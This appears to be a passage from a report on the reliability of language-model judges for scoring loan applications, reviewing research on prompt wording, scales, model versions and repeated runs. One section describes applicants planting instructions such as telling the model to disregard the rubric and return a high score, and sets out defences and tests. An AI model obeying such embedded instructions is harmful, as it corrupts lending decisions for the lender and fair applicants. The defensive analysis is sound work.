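Here *Y<sub>pj</sub>* is the score of text *j* under wording *p*, and *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the text's underlying quality, which does not depend on the wording. The threshold *β<sub>pk</sub>* is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring *k* or more, and *α<sub>p</sub>* measures how sharply that chance rises with quality.

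A credit applicant with an underlying quality of 0.7 has a 60% chance of scoring 4 or more when *α* is 2 and the threshold for that score is 0.5. If a different wording moves the threshold to 0.9, the chance drops to 40%. Calibration can correct the added severity that comes from higher thresholds, but it cannot restore the information lost when a lower *α* makes the scores separate good applicants from bad ones less clearly.

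Choi and colleagues altered each prompt in three small ways: typing errors in five words, three extra line breaks, and synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven models rated summaries, chat replies and images at temperature zero. For each wording, the researchers measured how much underlying quality varied among items with the same score. They divided the standard deviation of these figures across wordings by their mean, and counted a result below 0.1 as consistent. No model was consistent on every criterion. Results for text were mostly under 0.3 and sometimes under 0.1, but results for images reached 1.32.

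They report that larger models are steadier on text, but their figures only partly support this. GPT-4o had a lower figure than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 10 of 14 text criteria, but the larger of two Qwen3 models had the lower figure on just 7 of 14. Combining detailed instructions with a request to reason step by step also had mixed effects. When the models rated how natural a chat reply sounded, this combination lowered GPT-4o's figure from 0.28 to 0.01 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.11 to 0.47. A lender could not convert any of these numbers into points on its scale or into a number of applicants who would cross its cut-off, so the method is better for diagnosing a fault than for deciding whether it is tolerable.

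#### Different models respond to different changes

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, used stronger models and larger changes to the prompt. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked 153 undergraduate essays under 27 prompts, which combined three amounts of rubric, three amounts of information about the usual spread of marks, and three instructions on how to arrive at a mark. For Gemini, the amount of rubric explained 57% of the differences in error between prompts. The instruction on how to arrive at a mark explained 35% for GPT and 32% for Claude. For Claude, information about the spread of marks explained another 24%. Advice on prompts based on one model would therefore have misled a user of another.

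At one of the three universities, the typical error was 5.84 marks with the best combination of model and prompt and 10.94 with the worst. The worst combination was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark, which would have produced an error of 6.95. Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst after seeing the results, and they warn that the gap would probably be smaller on new essays.

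The same study contains some of the best evidence that prompts matter little. For individual essays, the choice among 27 prompts accounted for only 2.0% of the variation in Gemini's marks, 1.2% in Claude's and 0.4% in GPT's. Corsi and colleagues explain that a prompt may shift each mark by only two or three points, but that these shifts add up when they all go the same way. Keller's margin above the cut-off is also three points, but a lender could remove most of such a shift by calibrating its judge after every change of prompt.

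*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software built by RAND, an American research organization, that makes altered copies of texts with known scores and checks whether a judge gives each copy the score it should have. On school essays marked from 1 to 6, four judges gave the expected score to 60% of paraphrased copies on average, but to only 35% to 53% of copies with altered spacing or indentation. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce judges' accuracy more than paraphrasing does.

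Their other figures make that doubtful. Unaltered copies got the expected score only 37.5% of the time, so most of the errors must have some other cause. On answers to security-related requests, the order was reversed, with 57.5% for paraphrases and at least 72.5% for layout changes. Each test used about ten texts. The results also give little support to the idea that better models are steadier judges, since the cheapest of the four, Llama 4 Maverick, had the highest average on two of the three sets of written answers. The software is more useful than these first results, because Dev and colleagues released it under an open license and a lender could run it on several hundred of its own files.

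Of these rewording tests, only the one-borrower example concerned credit. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. The researchers gave four small open models two versions of each application, one set in a neighborhood with a large minority population and one in a mostly white neighborhood, and compared refusal rates with and without an added instruction in the prompt. Telling the model to ignore neighborhood demographics cut the gap for Llama 3.1 from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but raised it slightly for Qwen2.5, from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner instead increased its gap to 14.1 points. A lender cannot tell in advance whether such an instruction will narrow or widen the gap.

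Layout may have affected even this experiment. Each family of language models uses its own special markers to separate the instructions from the user's text. Agarwal and colleagues used one set of markers for all four models, and they caution that this may have changed how much weight the models gave to the added instruction. By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that two rewordings did not change racial differences in a hiring test of five current models.

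### What the applicant writes

The lender can standardize its own wording and layout, but the applicant writes part of the prompt. Keller may explain her reason for borrowing in one line or two pages, and her writing may be formal or casual.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured how writing style affects models' decisions on complaints to American financial firms. These complaints resemble the free text in a loan application more closely than essays do. The language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education, social status and place of residence, and were told to keep every fact. Those two models and a third, Jev, which returns a probability for each possible remedy, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint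 got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

Those percentages sound small partly because GPT-4o-mini awarded money in only 8.6% of cases. If it had awarded money at random at that rate, its decisions on two versions of a complaint would have differed about 16% of the time. They actually differed 3.8% of the time. For nearly 15% of complaints, the decision about money was not the same across all 36 styles.

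Little of this depended on the social group a writing style suggested. Older, better-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Material facts had far more influence than style. Changing the cause of the problem from the customer's own fault to a documented bank error moved the outcome at least 49 times as much as the largest difference between social groups. Priest also used two other language models to check whether the rewrites had kept the facts, and they flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. With the flagged versions removed, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate was still 94% of its original level.

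Researchers have often found that judges favor longer answers, though RAND's ten essays showed no clear effect in either direction. In a loan application, length is hard to separate from substance because a longer explanation usually contains more facts, and a lender should want those to count. Tests should therefore check whether the score changes when an explanation is lengthened without adding information.

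Applicants can also use any document they supply to give the model instructions, such as to disregard the rubric and return a high score. The model may follow them because it receives the lender's instructions and the applicant's words as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, here the lender's, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A broker's covering letter that calls the client "strongly recommended for approval" can have a similar effect even if the broker doesn't intend to deceive.

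#### Defences and how to test them

The most effective defence is to keep the applicant's text out of the step that produces the score. A first pass extracts facts into fixed fields, ordinary software checks them against permitted ranges and supporting documents, and the judge or a scorecard receives only the fields. An embedded instruction could still corrupt the extraction, for example by turning an income of $50,000 into $90,000. But the software can catch that error by comparing the figure with a payslip, while it could not check a manipulated score this way because no document shows the correct score. The drawback is that information that does not fit a field never reaches the judge.

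If the judge must read the original text, the lender can mark where it begins and ends, tell the model to treat it only as evidence, and send any file that appears to address the model to a person. The lender can also rewrite all free text in one standard style before scoring. When Priest tested this on 500 complaints, rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education levels by 94% and between social classes by 87%, and barely changed its response to material facts. With Jev, rewriting reversed the age and education gaps. Individual decisions did not become detectably more stable for either model, and at least one checker flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the rewritten texts. Rewriting can also remove signs of distress that a lender ought to notice, so Priest recommends keeping the original for the record and for human review.

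Combining several wordings also helped little. When Priest took the majority decision from three standard prompt styles, disagreement about money fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini, at three times the cost.

To test a defence, a lender can take old files and score several copies of each:

- the file unchanged, to show how much scores vary by themselves
- the same facts in another layout, style or length
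- the file with a harmless planted instruction
- the file with one material fact altered, which should change the score.

Someone has to check that the restyled copies kept their facts, or the lender will mistake the effect of a changed fact for the judge's sensitivity to style. The test also needs enough files to catch rare failures. If a planted instruction works on 1% of files, a test on 100 files has a 37% chance of finding no case, compared with 5% for a test on 300 files.

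## The output scale

Besides the wording and layout of its prompt, a lender has to choose the scale on which the model scores applicants. It can ask for a whole number from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, or for a letter, and the top of the scale can mean the safest applicants or the riskiest. A language model may judge the same file differently on each scale, even though a loan officer could easily convert one to another. Researchers have tested this on summaries, chat replies and similar texts, but not on loan or insurance files.

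The probabilities that the model computes for "1", "2" and so on depend partly on the file and partly on how readily the model writes each number regardless of the file. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured these number preferences by asking five small open models for random whole numbers. A model without preferences would give every number the same probability. Llama 3.1 and Prometheus 2, a model trained for judging, favored the highest number available, Gemma 2 favored both ends of the range, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral tended to answer 1. The preferences changed with the range and also when the request followed the instructions for a rating task, so a lender would have to measure them separately for each prompt.

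Preferences like these make scores bunch. If a judge with a scale of 0 to 100 nearly always answers in multiples of five, it is mostly using 21 of the 101 possible scores. Maria Keller's 78 would become a 75 or an 80. Raising the cut-off from 75 to 76 would refuse all the applicants bunched at 75.

### Range and number of points

A finer scale does not necessarily separate applicants better. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of chat replies for which the better reply was known, and counted how often both replies got the same score. Moving from a nine-point to a 99-point scale raised GPT-4o's ties from 17% to 20% of pairs and lowered its accuracy at picking the better reply from 84.0% to 81.7%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B tied fewer pairs on the finer scale, 24% instead of 35%, but its accuracy barely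 changed.

The choice of numbers can matter even if the number of points stays the same. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that renumbering a five-point scale as 0 to 4, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7 changes how well a judge agrees with people, though it should make no difference.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language models agreed best with people overall on a scale of 0 to 5, though they recommend no single scale for every task. Six models and twelve graduate students rated 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater is consistently harsher than the other. Between the models' average and the students' average,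 it was 0.853 on the scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The difference between the first two figures is too small to decide between those scales, and agreement on one set of chat replies was highest on the scale of 0 to 10.

Their comparison of each model with itself is more useful to a lender. They converted every score to a range of 0 to 1 and checked whether a model gave the same item the same score on all three scales. Agreement across scales averaged 0.949 when the models judged whether a text was toxic, but 0.740 when they judged open-ended chat replies, with GPT-4o at 0.822 and the small Mistral 7B at 0.479. A lender that has tested a cut-off of 75 out of 100 therefore can't assume that a cut-off of 3.75 out of 5 will accept the same people.

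There may be no score range that works best for every model and dataset. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of small open models and datasets, and each range performed best in at least one combination.

### Labels, rubric order and sample answers

Staff at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, came across another effect when they used a judge to score an AI financial adviser. They added one sample answer worth four points to the prompt, and the scores of unrelated answers moved. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, followed this up with a systematic test. Their basic prompt listed the rubric from score 1 to score 5 and included no sample answer. They then changed one feature at a time:

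- the order of the rubric, which ran from 5 down to 1 or in random order
- the score labels, which became the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v
- the reference answer, a sample answer to the same question with a stated score.

Five models scored 5,421 answers from four collections at temperature zero. The researchers measured stability by the share of scores that changed and by the average size of the change. For accuracy they used the correlation with human scores, or with GPT-4.1's scores for two collections that had no human ones. For tendency, they counted how often a judge gave each score. The changes on the largest collection, BiGGen Bench, were as follows:

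| Judge | Rubric from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

When GPT-4o's scores changed, they usually moved by one point, which is a quarter of the range on a five-point scale. Larger models' scores were mostly steadier, except when the prompt contained a reference answer.

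These changes hardly affected accuracy. Reversing the rubric changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, yet their rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. A lender that monitored only accuracy would see nothing wrong, as with a change of layout. Li, Dou and colleagues advise against random rubric order because it tends to make judges less accurate. That was true of most models they tested, but GPT-4o's rank correlation rose with random order on three of the four collections.

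The judges' scoring tendencies also persisted through most of the changes. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the answers under the basic prompt, and Mistral Small gave 4 more often than people did. Reference answers had a stronger effect. When the prompt included a reference answer scored between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give similar scores to the answers they were judging. A lender that puts a sample file marked "3" in its prompt could likewise shift other applicants' scores toward 3.

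### When a high number means high risk

A high credit score indicates low risk, but a high probability of default or a high hazard rating from an insurer indicates high risk. In much of the text that models learn from, higher numbers are better, as in five-star reviews. Padolsey reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that models often treat higher numbers as better even if the instructions define them as worse.

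Suppose Keller's lender asks for a risk score from 1 to 5, with 5 the riskiest, and its rubric puts her at 2. A judge that slips into the more usual scale, where higher is better, gives her a 4, and the lender refuses her. The same mistake turns a risky applicant's 4 into a 2, and that applicant gets the loan. Subtracting a constant from every score can't correct both errors, because they go in opposite directions. A judge might also read the scale correctly but avoid high numbers, which would make risky applicants look safer than they are.

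Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges follow the rubric or the number. They reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the criteria alone. They then converted each reversed score *s*<sub>r</sub> back to the normal direction:

$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s_r$$

On a scale of 1 to 5, a reversed 2 becomes a 4. A judge that follows the rubric should give the same converted score as before. Because judges can also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, the researchers ran the normal prompt twice and calculated

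$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where *A*<sub>repeat</sub> is the share of identical scores in the two normal runs and *A*<sub>reversed</sub> is the share that stayed the same after reversal and conversion.

On a collection of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores before the reversal but kept only 80.8% after it, a loss of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost only about four points, from 86.2% to 81.9%, and GPT-4o-mini lost 24.9. Across seven judges and five collections, 34 of the 35 combinations showed some loss, and 30 lost more than two points. Larger models did not always lose less. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion weights lost more than the 27-billion version on four of the five collections.

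When Kim and colleagues reran an unchanged prompt on BiGGen Bench, about 6% of GPT-4o-mini's scores and 19% of GPT-5-mini's changed. The Ant Group results are not corrected for this variation, so some of the changes that Li, Dou and colleagues attribute to labels and rubric order are probably noise.

For most judges, reversing the scale did the least damage when they could check a summary's claims against the source article, and more when they rated its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that reversal has less effect on criteria that give the judge something external to check, but safety ratings were among the worst affected despite having fairly explicit rules. If they are right, reversal would change scores for "debt payments exceed 35% of income" less than scores for "overall risk". Their measure counts changed scores but doesn't show which way they moved, so a lender would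 have to test whether reversal makes its judge harsher or more lenient.

The largest reported effect of a scale comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, the research organization where Padolsey works. When models rated how much sexism an item contained, the average was 1.68 on a scale of 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale of A to E. This result covers only one item, and because A stood for high sexism, the comparison changed the position of the worst answer as well as the type of label. In more limited tests in the project's published data, letter scales were only slightly less lenient. For GPT-4o on BiGGen Bench, replacing numbers with letters changed scores by an average of 0.21 points in either direction.

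A lender can avoid part of the problem by asking the model to score creditworthiness, with higher numbers for safer applicants, and using ordinary software to convert the result into a risk score. Chupilkin's credit prompt already gives higher numbers to safer applicants.

### The printed score and the weighted mean

At temperature zero, the model prints its most probable score, and the lender loses the other probabilities. If the vendor supplies them, the lender can instead calculate the weighted mean,

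$$m = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of score *k*. Here are three invented applicants on a five-point scale where 5 is the most creditworthy:

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Printed score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.70 |
| Second applicant | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.20 |
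| Third applicant | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 3 | 3.82 |

With a cut-off of 4 on the printed score, the lender accepts Keller and the second applicant and refuses the third, who has the highest mean. All three means are below 4, so the lender needs a lower cut-off if it uses the means instead. With a cut-off of 3.5, it accepts Keller and the third applicant.

Suppose a small change in the prompt moves 0.08 of Keller's probability from 4 to 3. If the lender uses the printed score, it drops to 3 and she loses the loan. If the lender uses the weighted mean, it drops only to 3.62 and she keeps the loan. The mean makes the jumps smaller, but an applicant just above any cut-off can still fail after a small shift, as someone at 3.52 would here.

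Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the printed score in 120 combinations of model, task and prompt, and the mean was more accurate in 92. When GPT-4o scored one reply at a time, using the mean raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Most of the gain came from pairs with tied printed scores, which the mean could often separate. When the printed scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. The mean would therefore be useful to a lender mainly for distinguishing between applicants with the same printed score, such as 4.

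The weighted mean works less well if the model writes an explanation before scoring. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation first, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1. The score then follows from one line of reasoning, and another run might produce a different one. Leaving out the explanation usually improved the weighted mean, but a lender that wants reasons before the score would have to give up that improvement.

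Access to the probabilities is the main practical obstacle. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which examines yes-or-no verdicts, notes that one commercial service returns only the 20 most probable tokens. That is enough for a five-point scale but not for all 101 scores from 0 to 100. Without the probabilities, the lender can run the prompt repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and average the scores. Keller's score distribution has a standard deviation of 0.94, so an average of ten runs would typically miss her true mean by 0.94/√10, or about 0.3, which is more than her 0.2 margin above the cut-off. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take about 90 runs.

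### Which remedies have been tested

Apart from the weighted mean, researchers have tried to remove a model's number preferences directly. Asato and colleagues add a correction to the raw value the model computes for each score *y*:

$$\lambda \ln \frac{1/K}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}$$

Here *K* is the number of possible scores, *P*<sub>random</sub>(*y*) is how often the model gives *y* when asked for a random number, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If a model using a five-point scale gives 4 as its random number 40% of the time, twice the uniform rate of 20%, a full-strength correction halves the weight of 4. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one.

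For sentence similarity, the version of the correction that took account of the task raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.619 to 0.715. Most of the gain came from Llama, which started at 0.075. The other four models gained about 0.02 on average. For the helpfulness of chat replies, the correction barely improved the ranking. Most of the models already gave too many 3s on that task, but they seldom chose 3 as a random number, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely.

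*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes subtracting a second model's weighted log-probabilities from the judge's, so that preferences the two models share cancel out. To use this method, the lender would need the score probabilities of two models with similar preferences.

Kim and colleagues compared two methods: scoring a file once in each direction and averaging the results, and averaging two runs in the same direction. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both same-direction averages in any of 20 comparisons. It did improve agreement with human ratings over a single run in 13 of 14 cases, but averaging two runs in the same direction also reduces noise. The reversed run is still useful as a test, because a lender can send a file to a person if the two directions lead to different decisions.

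Choosing the scale by testing it on old cases helps a little. Liu and colleagues selected the best scale and scoring method on one set of cases and tested them on another. The average rank correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.149 for a fixed scale of 1 to 5 and 0.181 for 1 to 10. Always picking the best option with hindsight would have given 0.257, so the scale chosen on old cases was often the wrong one for new cases.

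Li, Dou and colleagues got their most accurate scores by giving the judge a reference answer worth full marks. This may not carry over to lending. Their reference answered the same question as the answer under review, so the judge could compare the two directly. A lender could supply an ideal borrower's file, but that borrower's income, job and reason for borrowing would differ from Keller's, and the judge might mark her down for differences unrelated to whether she will repay.

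## Differences between models, versions and repeated runs

Even with a fixed prompt and output scale, the same file can get a different score if the lender switches to another company's model, if the vendor replaces the model with a newer version, or if the same version answers differently on another run. Lenders can calibrate a new model before using it and average out some of the variation between runs, but they have little control over when a vendor retires a version.

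### Twelve judges and one set of essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how essay grades differed between models, versions and repeated runs. Twelve models from four providers each scored 2,377 student essays at least three times. The essays included 977 practice papers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English school essays that two trained markers had also graded. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any scores, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results, but the only proof of the date is the author's own record.

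On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human marks (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6). All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed this 219-point spread in severity. The human marks are only a rough reference because they came from websites that correct practice essays, but the spread between judges does not depend on them.

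Trained human markers differ much less than model judges. On the English essays, the two markers' averages were never more than 1% of the score range apart, while the gap between the highest and lowest averages of the 11 judges tested on those essays was 15% to 33% of the range. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the markers'.

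The Portuguese scores also show how much each kind of change contributes to the total variation:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge's severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge's reaction to a topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge's reaction to a particular essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated run | 1,877 | 7.8% |

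Only about 60% of the variation in scores comes from the essays and their topics. Differences in the judges' overall severity have a standard deviation of 64 points (a variance of 4,048), and calibration can remove much of this. Judges also differ in how they react to particular essays, with a standard deviation of 59 points. A constant correction for each judge cannot remove these differences, because judges rank the essays differently. Averaging ten runs of one judge would cut the variance between repeated runs from 1,877 to 188 but would not change the other judge effects.

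This limits what a high dependability figure can prove. For one judge and *k* runs, Sunkavalli defines dependability as

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/k}$$

The variances in the table give a φ of 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But the formula has no term for severity, so a judge can have a φ of 0.96 and still mark everyone 189 points too low. Sunkavalli had also predicted that the judges would be as accurate as a second trained marker, but the best judge was that accurate on only one of the four sets of English essays.

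A judge's severity also depends on the rubric. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges' order from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English, against a preset minimum of 0.8. A lender therefore can't correct its own scores by subtracting a published figure for a model's severity.

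Judges' severity can also differ between strong and weak work. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below them for the strongest. Part of this is a statistical artefact, since essays with very low human marks include some that people marked too harshly. To check for this on the English essays, Sunkavalli grouped them by one marker's grades and compared the judges' scores with the other marker's. The pattern held on two sets of essays, disappeared on a third and reversed on the fourth.

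Correcting for judges' severity did not clearly change which judge agreed most with the human marks. After Sunkavalli made this correction, 16 pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking by agreement, but the largest swap was well within what chance could produce. Severity matters more to a lender that accepts every applicant above a fixed cut-off than to a researcher who only wants to rank judges.

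The 219-point spread came from scoring essays, not loan applications. On a scale of 0 to 100, it would be about 22 points, or seven times Maria Keller's margin above the cut-off. A credit file contains more hard figures than an essay, which may bring judges' scores closer together, but a study of essays cannot show whether this happens.

### Differences on financial material

In *MortarBench*, which used material closer to lending, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions about synthetic mortgage files, such as which deposits count as large. Accuracy, with partial credit for incomplete lists, ranged from 38.5% for Mistral Small to 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matched Gemini at 80.7%, but Gemini did better on yes-or-no questions (97.0% against 89.3%) and DeepSeek did better on lists of transactions (79.7% against 72.2%). A lender that swapped one for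 the other would see almost the same overall accuracy but different errors in its files. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the models were not asked to give a score.

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Visa had five models give examples of merchants at each of five risk levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put restaurants at the second-lowest level, while Grok 4 put them in the middle. Claude put betting at the fourth level, and the other four models put it at the fifth. The models disagreed about these businesses even though the risk levels from four of the five had a statistically significant correlation with real payment data, between 0.56 and 0.77.

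The models then scored their own and one another's written explanations out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanation 0.77 points higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.1 scored its own 0.33 points lower. This could matter in a system like Roy and Singh's, where a second copy of the same model reviews the first copy's draft.

### A new version of the same model

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. A positive number means that the newer one was more lenient:

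| Change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. They had no consistent direction, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. The models all ran on one Amazon platform, so changes in how Amazon ran them could account for part of a shift. The two Llama models also differ in generation and size, so the change from one to the other is not an ordinary update.

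When the model version changed, agreement with human marks rose in two cases, fell in two and showed no conclusive change in the fifth. This contradicted Sunkavalli's expectation before the study that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. A lender that tracked agreement would have had some warning of a shift, but would not have learned whether the new version was harsher or by how many points.

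The provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model partway through the study, after the Portuguese essays and before the English ones, and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. The study continued with 11 judges. A lender that relied on one judge would have had to stop scoring applicants or switch to a version it might not have tested.

Newer or larger models do not reliably judge better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, mainly on choosing the better of two answers. Of 18 comparisons between one model and the next in its series, only two showed an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the second smallest. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 was less accurate than the smallest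 (76.9% against 77.9%). Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next.

A test of which answer is better cannot detect how harshly a judge scores, so the MiniMax results do not show that updates are harmless. The small changes in accuracy that Yang and colleagues found are compatible with the large shifts in scores that Sunkavalli found. A lender that uses a cut-off therefore needs to test the scores themselves.

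Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges were less biased but still showed some bias. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts, while the MiniMax models changed between 11.7% and 14.7%, with the newest release at 14.7%. A measure of bias toward answers padded with empty text was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

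### Another run of the same version

Some variation between runs is deliberate, since it comes from the temperature setting. Sunkavalli found that a temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. Lowering the temperature makes scores more consistent but does not correct a harsh judge, and setting it to zero changed no judge's average score by more than nine points.

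A model hosted on a vendor's computers often gives different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero, where the answer should be the same every time. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

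*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order changes. The server processes requests from several customers in a batch, and the batch size can affect how the hardware divides up the sums. Keller's file might share a batch with three other requests on one run and thirty on the next. This slightly changes the raw values for "78" and "72", and if the two were almost equal, the model outputs the other score. When a model writes out its reasoning first, one different token near the beginning can also lead to a different conclusion.

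*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests. In the paper's own tests on financial tasks, such as answering questions about company filings, two small models gave identical output on all 16 runs, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time. The paper concludes that small models suit regulated work better.

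But size may not be the main reason. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with software that makes each result independent of the other requests in its batch. Each prompt gave the same output every time, even when eight requests arrived at once. With that feature off, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts, and the verdict varied on five.

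Suzuki also tested seven commercial models, each through two hosted services. The models judged whether documents for a medical device met a requirement, and each of the 14 combinations of model and service received the same 70 prompts five times a day for two days. Twelve of the combinations changed at least one verdict. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 6 of the 70 prompts through OpenAI's service, and Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 through Anthropic's. The supporting evidence was less stable than the verdicts, and Opus cited different passages on 23 prompts. A lender that kept only the verdicts would not notice when the same refusal was based on different facts.

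Most of these services could not be run at temperature zero. Eight rejected the setting, and the four Google services accepted it but did not apply it. Asking the models to reason less increased the number of changed verdicts in seven of the eight services that allowed it.

A model's consistency can also depend on the service used to access it. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on four prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The full text of its replies changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service and on two through Amazon's, which is too large a difference to be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts throughout each day but changed one or two overnight, which a one-day test would have missed. Suzuki works for a company that sells a repeatable alternative to these services, so an independent test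 would be useful. The study also did not measure which verdicts were correct.

Numerical scores also vary between runs. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) had five older models score a company chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, ten times each. At a temperature of 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a few answers 0 on some runs and 1 on others. At a temperature of 0, its scores barely varied. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied more at a temperature of 0 than at 1. Some replies broke the required format and caused the parser to record wrong scores, which a lender could mistake for a change in the model's judgment.

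The Visa study reports little variation between repeated runs, but its figures are poor evidence that judges are consistent. When the judges knew which model had written each explanation, the reported standard deviation over ten runs was 0.10 to 0.29 points out of 10. However, the printed prompt instructs the judge to carry out the ten runs itself and report the average and the spread. If the researchers used it as printed, the model may have produced all these figures in a single reply. Some totals also don't match the marks they are based on. GPT-5.1's five marks for Claude average 9.22, but the reported total is 9.02, a gap larger than the reported spread of 0.12.

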